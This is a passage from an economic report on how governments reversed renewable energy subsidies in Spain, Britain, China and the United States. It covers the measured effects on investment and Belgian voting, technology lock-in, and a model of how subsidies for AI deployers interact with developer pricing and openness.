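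Ministers argued that the tariff should be cut because panels had become much cheaper and consumers were paying for renewables through levies on their energy bills. In July 2015 the government forecast that these levies would reach £9.1 billion in 2020–21, against a limit of £7.6 billion. Britain's problem was much smaller than Spain's, however. It had spent only about 0.1% of GDP on renewables support in 2012, according to Mahalingam and Reiner.

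The September rush also shows why governments dislike giving notice. About 6,800 more systems joined the scheme that month than in August, each with the right to the old tariff for 20 years. If each produced 3,400 kilowatt-hours a year at 12.47 pence, they would cost consumers about £2.9 million a year, or £58 million over the 20 years. That is small for a national energy budget, but it came from a single month, and the rush was expected to continue until the end of the year.

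### China

The Chinese government avoided such a rush by giving no notice. On 31 May 2018, three government bodies changed the rules for solar power with immediate effect. The industry calls this the "531" policy, after the date.

The new tariffs for large solar farms were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 yuan per kilowatt-hour, depending on how sunny the region was, according to Climate Home News' *China solar industry struggles through sudden subsidy cuts*. They had been 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 yuan in 2013, but earlier reductions accounted for part of the drop. Rooftop and other small systems received a subsidy on top of the value of their power. It had been cut from 0.42 to 0.37 yuan the previous December and now fell to 0.32 yuan.

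The limits on quantity probably did more damage than the lower rates. The government set no target for new solar farms in 2018 and told local authorities not to approve any that needed a subsidy. It also capped small systems, previously unlimited, at 10 gigawatts for the year. Firms and households had installed 19.44 gigawatts of these in 2017 and 7.68 in the first three months of 2018, so at most 2.3 gigawatts remained for the rest of the year. A panel manufacturer in Guangdong province halted work on 11 megawatts of projects, and its marketing director said that a system that paid for itself in seven years with the subsidy would take more than ten without it.

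As in Spain, the authorities had fixed a price while costs fell. Between 2013 and 2018 the price of the most common type of panel dropped by 38.5%, but the authorities did not cut the subsidy for small systems until the end of 2017, when they reduced it by 11.9%. Local governments made the problem worse by approving more projects than the national plan allowed. Anhui province had a quota of 0.5 gigawatts in 2016 and built 2.55. By April 2018 China had 140 gigawatts of solar power, already above its 2020 target of 105.

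China funded its subsidies through a surcharge on electricity bills, which did not raise enough. At the end of 2017 the fund was 112.7 billion yuan short, including 45.5 billion for solar power. Another 10 gigawatts of small systems would add 4 billion yuan a year, or 80 billion over 20 years. Because of the shortfall, the owners of many existing plants were waiting for money the government owed them. China had not cut the tariffs for these plants, but a long delay in payment has a similar effect because the owner still has to pay interest to the bank.

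Some of the manufacturers' customers responded to the cut by immediately cancelling orders and demanding lower prices. Manufacturers had been expanding for a larger market, and the country's capacity to make polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, was due to grow by 57% that year. Most of the new plants were due to open between July and September, just after the government had removed much of the demand. These companies had invested relying on a subsidy that went to their customers. AI developers are in the same position when governments subsidise deployers.

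Installations fell less than the industry expected. The head of the Chinese solar industry association predicted 30–35 gigawatts of new capacity for 2018, but the country installed about 44, down from 53 the year before. Lower panel prices, partly a result of the cut, probably helped make up for the lost subsidy. Officials said they wanted companies to rely on the market instead of the government, and resources to be concentrated in the stronger firms. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, thought the cut should have come earlier.

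### United States

The United States has supported wind power mainly through a tax credit, which Congress created in 1992 and repeatedly let expire. A wind farm earns the credit on each kilowatt-hour it generates in its first ten years. When Congress renewed the credit in 2013, the maximum was 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to EIA. At that rate, a turbine that produces 6,000 megawatt-hours a year would earn $1.38 million over ten years. Under the rules before 2013, a turbine had to be running by the deadline to qualify, so an owner who finished a day late risked losing the entire credit.

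RMI, an American energy research organisation, reports that wind construction slumped in 2000, 2002 and 2004, after the tax credit had lapsed. Each time, developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline. When the credit expired at the end of 2001, Congress renewed it retroactively the following year. Construction was still slow in 2002, then recovered to almost 1,700 megawatts in 2003. Backdating a credit rewards firms that kept building, but it does not make up for turbines that more cautious firms never ordered.

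The largest swing came a decade later, when developers installed a record 13,131 megawatts in 2012 and only 1,087 in 2013, a fall of 92%, according to industry figures in TriplePundit's *U.S. Wind Energy Could Double, But It's Deja-vu All Over Again* (2014). Congress had renewed the credit on 2 January 2013, about a day after it lapsed. Installations still fell because suppliers, expecting to lose the credit, had slowed down in the months before the deadline and needed months more to get going again.

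The renewal also let a wind farm qualify if construction started before the end of 2013, so developers no longer had to finish quickly. The fall in completed wind farms therefore overstates the drop in activity, since about 12,000 megawatts were under construction when the year ended. New capacity recovered to 4,850 megawatts in 2014, still far below the peak (trade association count, reported in Inside Climate News' *Wind Industry, Riding Tax-Credit Rollercoaster, Reports Year of Growth*). As late as 2020, the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Electricity Production Tax Credit* set out three options for Congress: let the credit expire, extend it temporarily again or make it permanent.

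The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 provided for clean power tax credits until at least 2032, but a new tax law in July 2025 ended them early for wind and solar. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, a report for the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, explain that a project must either begin construction by July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 to qualify. A company that had planned a project for 2029 lost the promised support unless it started construction in time.

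Developers rushing to meet the July 2026 deadline effectively secured credits for more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity, according to an estimate by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited by Groom. The credits are worth at least 30% of a project's cost. Developers can qualify by starting work on the site, buying major equipment or spending part of the budget, and they then have four years to finish. The rules for qualifying were still unsettled in June 2026, when a court struck down the tax agency's guidance for wind and solar projects, although Acharya (2026), in *Solar, wind project impacts likely limited after court vacates IRS tax guidance*, expected little disruption.

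The U.S. government relied less on falling equipment costs to justify ending the credits than the other governments did. In the U.S. Department of Energy's statement, energy secretary Chris Wright argued that about 35 years of subsidy was enough. He also said that wind and solar need too much land and too many power lines, and raise electricity prices because they don't produce power all the time. These costs are real, and comparing power plants alone can miss them. However, Groom cites an analysis by the investment firm Lazard in which large solar plants and onshore wind are the cheapest sources of new power even without subsidies. The energy marketplace LevelTen expects the end of the credits to raise contract prices for wind and solar power by 40–50%, in which case consumers may pay some of what taxpayers save through higher electricity bills.

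Official figures up to late 2026 do not show a collapse in building. Solar additions fell from 30.8 gigawatts in 2024 to 27.2 in 2025, but companies planned 43.4 for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Plans often slip, and in June analysts at S&P Global expected 38 gigawatts for the year, which would still be a record. In September, EIA's data pointed to another 82.7 gigawatts of renewables and batteries over the following 12 months, as Lewis reported in *EIA* (2026).

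Developers have not started building much of the planned capacity, however. EIA's July 2026 inventory lists 278 gigawatts of planned power plants of all kinds, of which developers had begun or finished building 92, according to EcoPortal's *EE. UU. tiene 186 GW de proyectos eléctricos planificados sin construcción iniciada* (2026). Work had not started on 64% of the solar capacity, or about 77 gigawatts. EcoPortal links this to subsidy cuts and other federal obstacles, but the share was higher, at 81%, for natural gas, which the government favours. Long queues are normal for power projects. Some of the solar projects may also have secured their credits by buying equipment before starting construction.

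Cancellations followed a similar pattern. Using EIA data, Taylor and Reolfi count 13.1 gigawatts of clean power cancelled in 2025, or 4.7% of what developers had planned at the start of the year, compared with 1.5 gigawatts, or 2.9%, for fossil fuels. Clean power cancellations have been rising since 2022, the year Congress passed the most generous credits, so the 2025 law cannot explain the whole increase. The administration also blocked permits on federal land, halted offshore wind projects and imposed tariffs on imports.

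The biggest effects may not appear until the four-year window closes in 2030. MIT researchers estimate that the United States will still build 74% of the clean capacity it would have added under the 2022 law (reported in DiGangi 2026, *IRA clean energy gains mostly on track despite OBBBA, says MIT study*). Groom cites a forecast by the research group Energy Innovation that new large solar and wind capacity will start to shrink in the early 2030s.

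### What the five countries have in common

Each government set support per unit of power or as a share of investment and mostly let the market decide how much to build, which made the total cost hard to control. When panels became cheaper, the same tariff brought a higher profit, more people applied, and the budget grew. Spain and China lowered their rates long after this had begun. Germany reacted sooner, but its formula also lagged behind falling panel prices. Wind in the United States is a partial exception, because Congress often let the tax credit expire on schedule, and the uncertainty was mainly about whether Congress would renew it.

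Most of these histories therefore offer a strong budget case for cutting the rate paid to new projects, and for doing so early. If a government waits, most of the cost will lie in contracts it has already signed. It then has to raise electricity bills, use taxes or borrow, as Germany and Spain did in different ways; break its promises, as Spain also did; or delay payments, as China did.

Governments also face a trade-off in how much notice they give before a cut. With several months' notice, as in Britain in 2015, people rush to claim the old rate. With no notice, as in China, firms that have already bought land or expanded factories lose money. Frequent small cuts on a known schedule reduce both problems because missing any one deadline makes little difference. A household that installs panels a month late loses little if the tariff has fallen by 1%, but an 87% cut may mean the panels are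 no longer worth buying.

Some AI incentives have the same open-ended design. A US state that waives sales tax on data centre equipment does not decide how much companies will buy, which helps explain why the exemption costs Texas so much. Repealing it would save money faster than closing a feed-in tariff does, because the state has not promised 20 years of payments for last year's servers. The state would therefore have less reason to break its word to existing recipients. This is an inference from how the schemes work.

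Case histories cannot establish how much of the change in investment the subsidies caused. Spain cut support during a severe recession, when banks were also lending less. Italy had a recession too, but it cut its tariffs more slowly and less severely. Mahalingam and Reiner report that Italy's new wind capacity fell 92%, from 1,266 megawatts in 2012 to 105 in 2014. Spain's fell 97% over the same two years. Because Italy also reduced its support, the comparison doesn't show that the recession caused the declines, but it does suggest that the severity of Spain's cuts may explain less than the Spanish figures alone imply.

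In the United States, by contrast, demand for electricity from data centres is growing so fast that it may hide the damage from ending the tax credits. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, reports in *America's Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) that natural gas capacity under development grew by 62% from 2024 to 2025. A company that would have built a solar farm may have switched to gas because the credit was ending, or because it wanted power at night for a data centre.

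We also can't tell from a boom and slump alone whether a country built less in total than it would have with steady support. American developers installed 19,068 megawatts of wind power from 2012 to 2014, an average of 6,356 a year. If they would have built about that much each year with a steady credit, the lapse only moved projects from one year to another. If they would have built 8,000 a year, the lapse reduced the total by nearly 5,000 megawatts. Deciding between these requires an estimate of what they would have built without the lapse.

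These five cases are likely to make reversals look more disruptive than they usually are, because spectacular reversals like Spain's are better documented than quiet, well-timed tariff cuts. The official series also count only megawatts, so they don't distinguish a carefully built solar farm from a careless one of the same size.

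## Measured responses of investors and voters to cuts

To estimate what a country would have built without a subsidy cut, researchers usually compare places or years in which the government kept its promises with those in which it didn't.

### Retroactive cuts in Europe

*The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* gives the most direct estimate of the effect of retroactive subsidy changes. It found that such a change lowers the rate of investment by about 45% for solar power and 16% for onshore wind. A country that would otherwise have added 1,000 megawatts of each in a year would add about 550 of solar and 840 of wind.

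The difference-in-differences method estimates the effect of a cut by comparing a country that made one with a similar country that did not. Suppose a country cuts payments to existing solar plants, and new capacity falls from 1,000 megawatts a year to 400. Over the same years, new capacity in a neighbour that kept its promises falls from 1,000 to 800. This suggests that the first country would have dropped to 800 anyway, so the cut explains only the fall from 800 to 400, a reduction of 50% rather than 60%. A regression can make this comparison for many countries and years at once.

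This comparison is valid only if investment in both countries would have followed the same trend without the cut. That may not be true, because governments tend to break promises when they run out of money, as Spain's did during its recession. Investment in a country in fiscal crisis might have fallen further than elsewhere anyway.

The estimated effect of Spain's tariff change can change completely depending on which neighbouring country Spain is compared with. The table uses 2012 and 2013 investment figures that IPE, a magazine for pension investors, took from the consultancy Bloomberg New Energy Finance. Spain replaced its tariffs in 2013, and its investment fell by 65%, from $3.1 billion to $1.1 billion. The last column compares the $1.1 billion with what Spain would have invested if it had followed each country's trend.

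| Comparison country | 2012 | 2013 | Change | Spain's 2013 investment compared with that trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $11.6bn | $13.1bn | +13% | 69% lower |
| France | $6.2bn | $4.1bn | −34% | 46% lower |
| Germany | $26.2bn | $14.1bn | −46% | 34% lower |
| Italy | $15.2bn | $4.1bn | −73% | 32% higher |

Spain's reversal looks very damaging compared with Britain but harmless compared with Italy. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reversal, because Germany, France and Italy were restricting support for new projects or leaving its future unclear, and Spain had already begun cutting payments to existing plants in 2010. Using data from many countries over 18 years averages out some of these differences, but it doesn't help if the countries that broke their promises were consistently the ones in trouble.

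The gap between solar and wind is some evidence that the fiscal crisis is not the whole explanation. Both need large loans, so a shortage of credit should have hurt both, yet the estimated effect on wind is only about a third of the effect on solar. But solar also had more extreme booms, such as Spain's in 2008, and part of the 45% may reflect booms that would have ended anyway.

Governments also tend to cut support for old and new projects at about the same time. Spain closed its tariff to new plants in 2012, between two rounds of cuts to existing ones. A firm that can't get a tariff has little reason to build, however much it trusts the government. Unless the regression fully separates the effect of losing the tariff from the effect of mistrust, 45% is too high an estimate for mistrust alone.

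The Norwegian team argues that the damage is likely to last "once the seed of mistrust is sown". An average effect can't show this by itself, because investment that is 45% lower for four years has the same four-year average as investment that is 90% lower for two years and then recovers fully.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size, partly because theory predicts the direction. In Boomsma and Linnerud's model, investors who fear a retroactive cut hold back from investing. Hagspiel, Dalby and colleagues model investors who expect such a cut and keep updating their estimate of when it will come. If one broken promise leads investors to expect another sooner, they could remain cautious for years, although a government that keeps its word for long enough might regain their trust.

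### The American wind credit

Lapses in the American wind credit affected only new projects, so developers had reason to hurry when they expected it to end. Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, estimated how much they hurried and what it cost.

In Chen's model, a developer with a grid connection can build now and be sure of the credit, or wait for better and cheaper turbines and risk losing it. The choice depends on how likely the developer thinks renewal is. From the end of 2015 the government committed to the credit for several years, so Chen assumed that developers were then certain it would exist the following year. Chen used their behaviour in that period to estimate how willing they were to build without a deadline. If more of them built in an earlier year than the model could otherwise explain, Chen inferred that they doubted Congress would renew the credit.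 Chen estimates that developers in 2011 put the chance of renewal at about 30%.

Chen then simulated what would have happened if developers had been certain of renewal all along. There would have been 52.7% fewer new projects in 2011 and, on average, 24.1% more in each year from 2012 to 2018. The delayed projects would have started 3.56 years later. Over 11 years, the total number of wind farms would have been about the same.

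The boom and slump seem mostly to have moved projects from one year to another. The rush still did harm because developers bought older turbines than they would have if they had waited. Without the uncertainty, total capacity would have been 6.3% higher and output 8.7% higher. Chen estimates that removing the uncertainty would have brought society a net gain of $5.9 billion over the wind farms' lives, after subtracting the environmental benefits lost by building later. Nagy and colleagues predicted the same pattern of earlier but smaller investment, though for a different reason.

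Uncertainty about renewal also made the credit more expensive for the government. Chen calculates that a dependable credit could have been $2 per megawatt-hour (about 9%) lower and done as much good, which would have saved $12,000 a year on a turbine producing 6,000 megawatt-hours annually. Telling developers earlier whether the credit would be renewed, without making renewal any more likely, would have achieved only 14% of the total gain, because most of the loss came from developers expecting less support in future.

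These results depend on how Chen infers developers' beliefs. If the model leaves out anything else that made 2011 an unusually good year to build, it would make developers look more pessimistic than they were. The model also assumes that developers expected a lapsed credit never to return, although Congress had revived it several times.

A rush to beat a deadline explains why building peaks beforehand, but not why it stalls so badly afterwards. Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* traces the stall to the contracts under which developers sell power to utilities. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents. The developer can accept 3 cents if the credit is certain, but needs 5 cents if it is certainly gone. A utility that values the power enough will pay 5 cents.

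When it's unclear whether Congress will renew the credit, the developer's bank assumes that it won't, so the developer can't sign for less than 5 cents. The utility doesn't want to pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would keep the difference if Congress did renew. So the utility waits, even if the power would be worth 10 cents to it. The two sides could agree on one price with the credit and another without it. They didn't, according to Barradale, because utilities had not worked out what they would do without the credit and did not want to show Congress that they could manage.

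In early 2005, when renewal of the wind tax credit was uncertain, one utility asked each developer for one bid with the credit and one without, and the bids differed by exactly the value of the credit. Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences, and about 300 (8–9%) responded in May 2006. On average, they thought a third of American wind projects would go ahead if the credit disappeared for good, and fewer than one in ten thought that none would. For their own projects, developers estimated 42% and buyers of wind power 48%.

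The survey received so few replies that it may not represent the industry, and people who benefit from a subsidy have a reason to say they need it. However, Chen's estimates also suggest that many projects could survive without the credit. About 22% of wind farms would have made no profit without it, counting the cost of turbines but not other startup costs.

Metcalf's *Investment in Energy Infrastructure and the Tax Code* gives the credit a larger role. It compares wind investment with the yearly cost of owning a wind farm after taxes and credits, and finds that a 10% rise in this cost goes with roughly 10–20% less investment. A lapse in the credit makes wind power more expensive and its price harder to agree on, so some of the apparent response to cost could be the waiting that Barradale describes. If so, the slumps exaggerate how much wind power needed the subsidy.

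Barradale's respondents also thought that state quotas, which require electricity suppliers to get a certain share of their power from renewables, were more likely to last than the tax credit or guaranteed prices. Barradale adds that lenders rarely counted on a municipal utility cash subsidy that needed a budget vote every year. This weakens the argument that a subsidy reversal also makes firms doubt safety rules. If energy investors judge each policy separately, AI firms may too, and may expect a rule that costs the government little to outlast a grant.

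### Putting a price on policy risk

Another approach is to estimate how much investors would need to be paid to accept a risk. Researchers can infer this from a choice experiment, in which investors choose repeatedly between hypothetical projects. Asking directly works badly because few people have such a price in mind, and developers might exaggerate if they think a minister will see their answer.

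For example, one project might earn 30 cents per kilowatt-hour under a secure scheme, while the other earns 33 cents under a scheme that might close before the project is ready. Researchers vary the features and find the score for each one that best predicts the choices. A common formula for the probability of choosing the risky project is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the risky project's total score minus the secure project's.

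Suppose each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds 0.4 to a project's score and the risk of closure subtracts 1.2. If both projects pay the same, the risky one scores 1.2 lower (d = −1.2) and 23% of developers choose it. If the risky project pays 3 cents more, the scores are equal and developers split evenly. The price of the risk is therefore 1.2 divided by 0.4, or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Lüthi and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *The price of policy risk*, used this kind of experiment with 63 European solar developers, who made 25 choices each. From these choices they could put a price on particular policy risks, including how long official procedures take and the uncertainty when a scheme is close to its capacity limit. The second risk resembles the threat of closing a subsidy to newcomers.

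Governments could use such prices to decide whether to remove a risk or pay investors to bear it. In the example above, abolishing the limit would let the government offer a tariff 3 cents lower. But the limit also protects the budget, and Spain's experience with uncapped support suggests that removing it can cost far more than the lower tariff saves.

Households seem to dislike policy risk too. In *The price of risk in residential solar investments*, Petrovich, Carattini and Wüstenhagen ran a choice experiment in Switzerland and gave information to randomly chosen participants. When policy risk was on people's minds, fewer intended to buy solar panels, especially among cautious people. Participants minded changing electricity prices less, provided they were guaranteed a minimum price for the power they sold.

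Random assignment avoids the problem with the European comparison, because a fiscal crisis can't influence who receives which information. However, participants in these experiments don't spend any money, and a developer who turns down a risky project in a survey might accept it if there were no better one. The experiments also show how people respond when a risk is pointed out to them, but many buyers of subsidised panels or AI software may never think about that risk.

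### Uncertainty across the whole economy

Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, measured how uncertainty about climate policy affects American firms in general. They built a monthly index from the share of 7.87 million newspaper articles that discuss this uncertainty. Because a recession could both change climate policy and reduce investment, they also identified 146 events between 1985 and 2019, such as bills, court rulings and presidential decisions, that had mainly political or climate-related causes. They measured how much newspaper coverage of climate policy rose around each one.

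They also had to separate uncertainty from the direction of policy, since firms may respond to a stricter rule whether or not they are unsure about it. They classified each event as tightening or loosening climate policy and removed the part of the coverage that this classification explained. Uncertainty can rise or fall when climate policy weakens. It fell when the Supreme Court suspended limits on power plant emissions in 2016, because firms knew what to expect for a while, and rose when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017.

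A 50% rise in the index, roughly the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, lowers private investment by about 2% after two years and output by about 0.5%. Gavriilidis and colleagues also found that, across 11,871 listed firms, investment fell by about 2% on average and spending on research and development (R&D) by 1.6%. Investment fell by a further 0.8% in firms whose managers were talking about climate change more than usual on calls with investors.

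These effects are much smaller than the 45% fall in European solar investment, but the figures don't conflict. The solar figure describes a single subsidised industry after a government broke its promise, while these effects are averages over thousands of firms, most of which build nothing that depends on climate policy. The index covers treaties and emissions rules as well as subsidies, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of a subsidy reversal.

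The result for mining, oil, gas and utility companies is more relevant to AI safety. These firms invested more when uncertainty rose, at least for a time, while their R&D spending fell sharply. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that they were rushing to complete projects before rules tightened. This resembles the worry that AI deployers will rush to launch systems and neglect safety work that takes years to pay off. The parallel is loose, because these companies feared regulation rather than the loss of a subsidy, and R&D is not safety spending. Across all firms, R&D fell slightly less than investment, so spending that takes longer to pay off doesn't always fall more.

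### Voters in Belgium

De Groote, Gautier and Verboven (2024), in *The political economy of financing climate policy*, examined how Belgian voters reacted to one of Europe's most generous solar schemes. From 2006, the country's three regions, Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels, paid households for the solar power they produced and credited their bills for power they fed into the grid. The support promised up to 2016 was worth €9.2 billion, or about €1,940 for every household, with or without panels.

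The regional governments hadn't expected so much solar adoption. Flanders had planned for 16.5 megawatts of solar capacity by 2010 but had more than 260 megawatts of small systems by the end of 2009. Much of the subsidy was spread over many years. De Groote and colleagues cite earlier research showing that households heavily discount such payments, so the governments had taken on large debts for payments that buyers valued at much less.

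To cover the cost, Flanders introduced a charge of around €100 a year for most households in 2015, along with a fee for panel owners. Wallonia left part of the bill to future consumers and shortened payments to existing owners from 15 years to 10.

De Groote and colleagues compared regional elections before the programmes (1995, 1999 and 2004) with those after they began (2009, 2014 and 2019). The method was again difference-in-differences, but since every municipality had some panels, they compared places with many and places with few. An additional 10 percentage points of households with panels lowered the vote share of the parties that had introduced the subsidies by 3.7 points, or by 7.9 points after allowing for differences in income, education, housing and other characteristics. The uncertainty range for the second estimate is about 3.5 to 12.4 points.

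They then tested whether the lost votes came from panel owners or their neighbours. A household votes where it lives, so if only panel owners were angry, panels in the next municipality should not affect the local result. But governing parties lost votes where neighbouring municipalities had many panels, by an amount similar to the main estimate or larger. Most of the lost votes seem to have come from people without panels, who paid the surcharges and got little in return. Panel owners may have rewarded the government, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

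The socialist parties lost votes in both Flanders and Wallonia, and the radical right gained. The green parties' vote did not clearly change, so the result is less likely to reflect only changing views about the environment. The effect was about twice as large in Flanders, where current consumers paid most of the bill. This gives governments an electoral reason to let the debt build up, as Spain did.

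The timing, however, casts doubt on this explanation. The loss was already 6.7 points in 2009, well before the largest charges, and by the end of that year Flemish households had installed only a quarter of the capacity they would have three years later. De Groote and colleagues suggest that voters foresaw the cost. Places where many people would later buy panels may also have been turning against the governing parties for some other reason. The elections before 2009 show no significant sign of such a trend, and a gradual trend too small to detect could not explain so large a drop. Any other cause would have to be something that changed between 2004 and 2009.

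The study measures how voters reacted to an expensive subsidy and the charges that paid for it, not to a cut. It still suggests another reason why governments break promises. Once a scheme is running, the people who pay for it can outnumber those who benefit, and a government that honours its contracts may lose the payers' votes. Cutting payments doesn't necessarily win those votes back. In Flanders, the punishment from voters was larger in 2019, after the government had imposed its fee on panel owners, than before.

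Belgian voters could see the panels on their neighbours' roofs and the charge on their bills. De Groote and colleagues are unsure whether a smaller, less visible scheme would provoke the same response. If visibility matters, a tax exemption for a large data centre is more likely to lose votes for a government than a tax deduction for chatbot subscriptions, and so more likely to end early.

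## How subsidised adoption ties firms to a technology or supplier

When a government ends a subsidy, firms still have the equipment, skills and contracts they acquired under it. Lock-in occurs when past adoption makes it costly to switch to a better alternative. A firm can become locked in to a type of technology, such as one design of solar panel, or to one company's product, such as a developer's AI model.

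### How a short subsidy can settle a market

Many technologies improve with use, because users discover faults and makers fix them. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designs had spent time in the air. In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Firms buy one after another in an unpredictable order. Half of them are better suited to A and half to B, and each new buyer gets a version that reflects what earlier buyers learned.

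Suppose firms choose between technologies A and B. Each firm gains $100 from the one that suits it and $85 from the other, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds $4 to its value. At first every firm buys what suits it. But once A is four purchases ahead, its lead is worth $16, which outweighs the $15 disadvantage for firms suited to B. From then on everyone buys A. The same happens if B gets four purchases ahead. Without a subsidy, each technology has an even chance of winning.

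If the government pays $20 to each buyer of A, even firms suited to B buy A, because it gives them at least $105 instead of the $100 they would get from B. After four purchases and $80 in subsidies, the government can stop paying and everyone will still buy A. If it stops after only two purchases, firms suited to B go back to buying B, but the chance that everyone eventually buys A is 75% instead of 50%.

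In this model, reversing the outcome later costs far more. After 50 purchases of A, a firm suited to B gains $285 from A and only $100 from B, so the government would have to pay it more than $185 to choose B. This is true even if B had more potential. If each purchase of B added $8 instead of $4, even a firm suited to A would gain $485 from B after 50 purchases of B, compared with $300 from A after 50 purchases of A. But no single buyer has a reason to go first. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive the losing technology and that large ones may drive out the leader.

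The result depends on improvement continuing. If learning levels off for both technologies, Arthur notes, they can share the market.

Nuclear power may be an example. According to the abstract of a paper by the economist Robin Cowan, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear power reactors* (2011), light-water reactors dominate the market largely because the US Navy adopted them early for submarines. By the time other designs were ready, light water was entrenched. Issues in Science and Technology's *Unlocking Clean Energy* argues that this now keeps out newer designs that could be safer and cheaper. The claim is hard to test because the other designs were never developed as much.

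### What solar manufacturers did during the boom

In *The Two Faces of Market Support* (2013), Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues asked whether subsidised demand for solar panels drew manufacturers away from new designs. They interviewed 24 managers at nine companies in Europe, China, the United States and Japan, which together had about 15% of the world market. They also interviewed 16 outside experts, including investors and policymakers, and searched 163 annual reports. The interviews focused on 2004 to 2010, when subsidies drove almost all the market's growth.

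Subsidised demand raised spending on research, because companies selling established crystalline silicon panels paid for research out of their sales and start-ups with newer designs found it easier to attract venture capital. But the established companies increased their spending on production even faster. Among 25 listed manufacturers of crystalline silicon cells, average research spending fell from 5.1% of sales in 2005 to 1.5% in 2010. At those averages, a company would have had to more than triple its sales to keep its research budget the same.

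Managers gave several explanations. Profits were so high that there was little pressure to improve the product. Equipment suppliers began to sell complete production lines, which made expanding a factory easier than developing a new kind of cell. Companies also moved engineers from research to building factories because they couldn't hire fast enough. Most of those interviewed said they were short of people, not money. AI deployers may face a similar shortage if the few employees who understand a system well enough to test it also have to launch the next one.

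The boom made it harder for newer designs to reach the market. Established panels became cheaper as factories grew, so a start-up needed a much larger factory to compete. One manager said a 20-megawatt pilot plant had been enough a few years earlier, but 100 megawatts now seemed more reasonable. In 2010 crystalline silicon, the established technology, had 86% of the market.

Managers also told Hoppmann and colleagues that they cut back on both research and factories when they were unsure about future demand, and that smaller companies were more exposed. A subsidy can therefore pull staff away from research while it lasts, and doubts about whether it will continue can then shrink the research budget.

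These findings come mostly from interviews, and managers may have explained their choices in hindsight. Research normally takes a smaller share of sales as an industry grows, and a few young companies with very high research spending may have raised the 2005 average. The study shows how a better panel could lose out, but it doesn't show that this happened.

Later research partly supports the worry. In *Supporting energy technology deployment while avoiding unintended technological lock-in*, Haelg, Waelchli and Schmidt (2018) warn that deployment support can lock in the current leader too early, and they model how the design of German solar subsidies affects which technology wins. In *Beyond Innovation and Deployment*, Nuñez-Jimenez, Knoeri, Hoppmann and colleagues (2022) simulated 45 versions of Germany's mix of research funding and deployment support. In some cases, a small change in policy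 produced a large change in the outcome, as in Arthur's model when the market is close to tipping.

Other studies emphasise the gains in innovation. Zachmann, Serwaah and Peruzzi (2014), in *When and how to support renewables*, found that deployment support and research funding are both associated with more new knowledge, and that the two do more in combination. Gerarden (2018), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled how subsidies for buyers can encourage solar manufacturers to cut costs through innovation. Both results are compatible with those of Hoppmann and colleagues, who also found that research grew but were concerned with how much of it went into new designs.

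### When one company owns the technology

Arthur's technologies have no owner to set a price, whereas an AI developer sets its own price and can influence how hard it is for a customer to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* models this choice with one deployer, one established developer and a rival that arrives in the second of two periods.

The deployer adapts the developer's AI model to its own product, for example by writing instructions, connecting data and testing the results. More adaptation makes a better product, which people use more. The developer charges a fee for each unit of use and decides how open to be, meaning how much information, how many tools and what rights it provides for adapting its model. If Q is the amount of adaptation, the deployer's costs are:

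- First period: c × Q² / (1 + η₁)
- Second period, staying with the developer: c × Q² / [(1 + k × Q₁)(1 + η₂)]
- Second period, switching to the rival: c × Q² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Here c sets the general level of costs, η₁ and η₂ are openness in each period, and Q₁ is the amount of adaptation in the first period. k measures how much the deployer's experience with this AI model lowers the cost of adapting it again. Openness in the first period also helps the rival, because the deployer can reuse published tools and methods after switching. In the second period both companies charge the same low fee and are fully open, so the deployer stays if k × Q₁ is at least as large as η₁, meaning that its private experience is worth at least as much as the public knowledge that makes switching easier.

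The developer has three possible strategies:

| Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | What the deployer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Defend | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Low | Restricted, but less than under Defend | Stays |

When experience matters little, the developer lets the deployer leave, because keeping it would cost too much current income. When experience matters more, the developer tries to keep the deployer by publishing less. When experience matters a great deal, the developer does better by charging a low fee, because this encourages heavy use and the experience gained keeps the deployer from leaving.

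### Who captures an AI subsidy

The same researchers add a subsidy for each unit of use. If the developer doesn't react, the deployer pays less, adapts more and earns more. But the subsidy also increases use, which makes a high fee more attractive to the developer. A developer that would otherwise have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend.

The table applies the researchers' formulas to the values in one of their illustrations, with k set at 0.185. Money is in arbitrary units, and profits are summed over the two periods.

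| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.50 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's strategy | Dominate | Defend |
| First-period fee | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| What the deployer pays after the subsidy | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| First-period use | 3.43 | 2.08 |
| Second-period use | 8.59 | 8.13 |
| Developer's profit | 9.62 | 11.70 |
| Deployer's profit | 25.24 | 22.22 |
| Government spending | 0 | 5.10 |

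The developer raises its fee by more than three times the subsidy. The government spends 5.10, the developer gains about 2.1 and the deployer loses about 3.0. The deployer also uses AI less than it would have without the subsidy.

This case is unusual, and with these values it occurs only if k is between about 0.180 and 0.187. When k is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy reduces lock-in instead, because the developer switches from Defend to Harvest, opens its model fully and lets the deployer leave. For all other values of k, the developer keeps its strategy and its fee, and the deployer gets the full subsidy on each unit.

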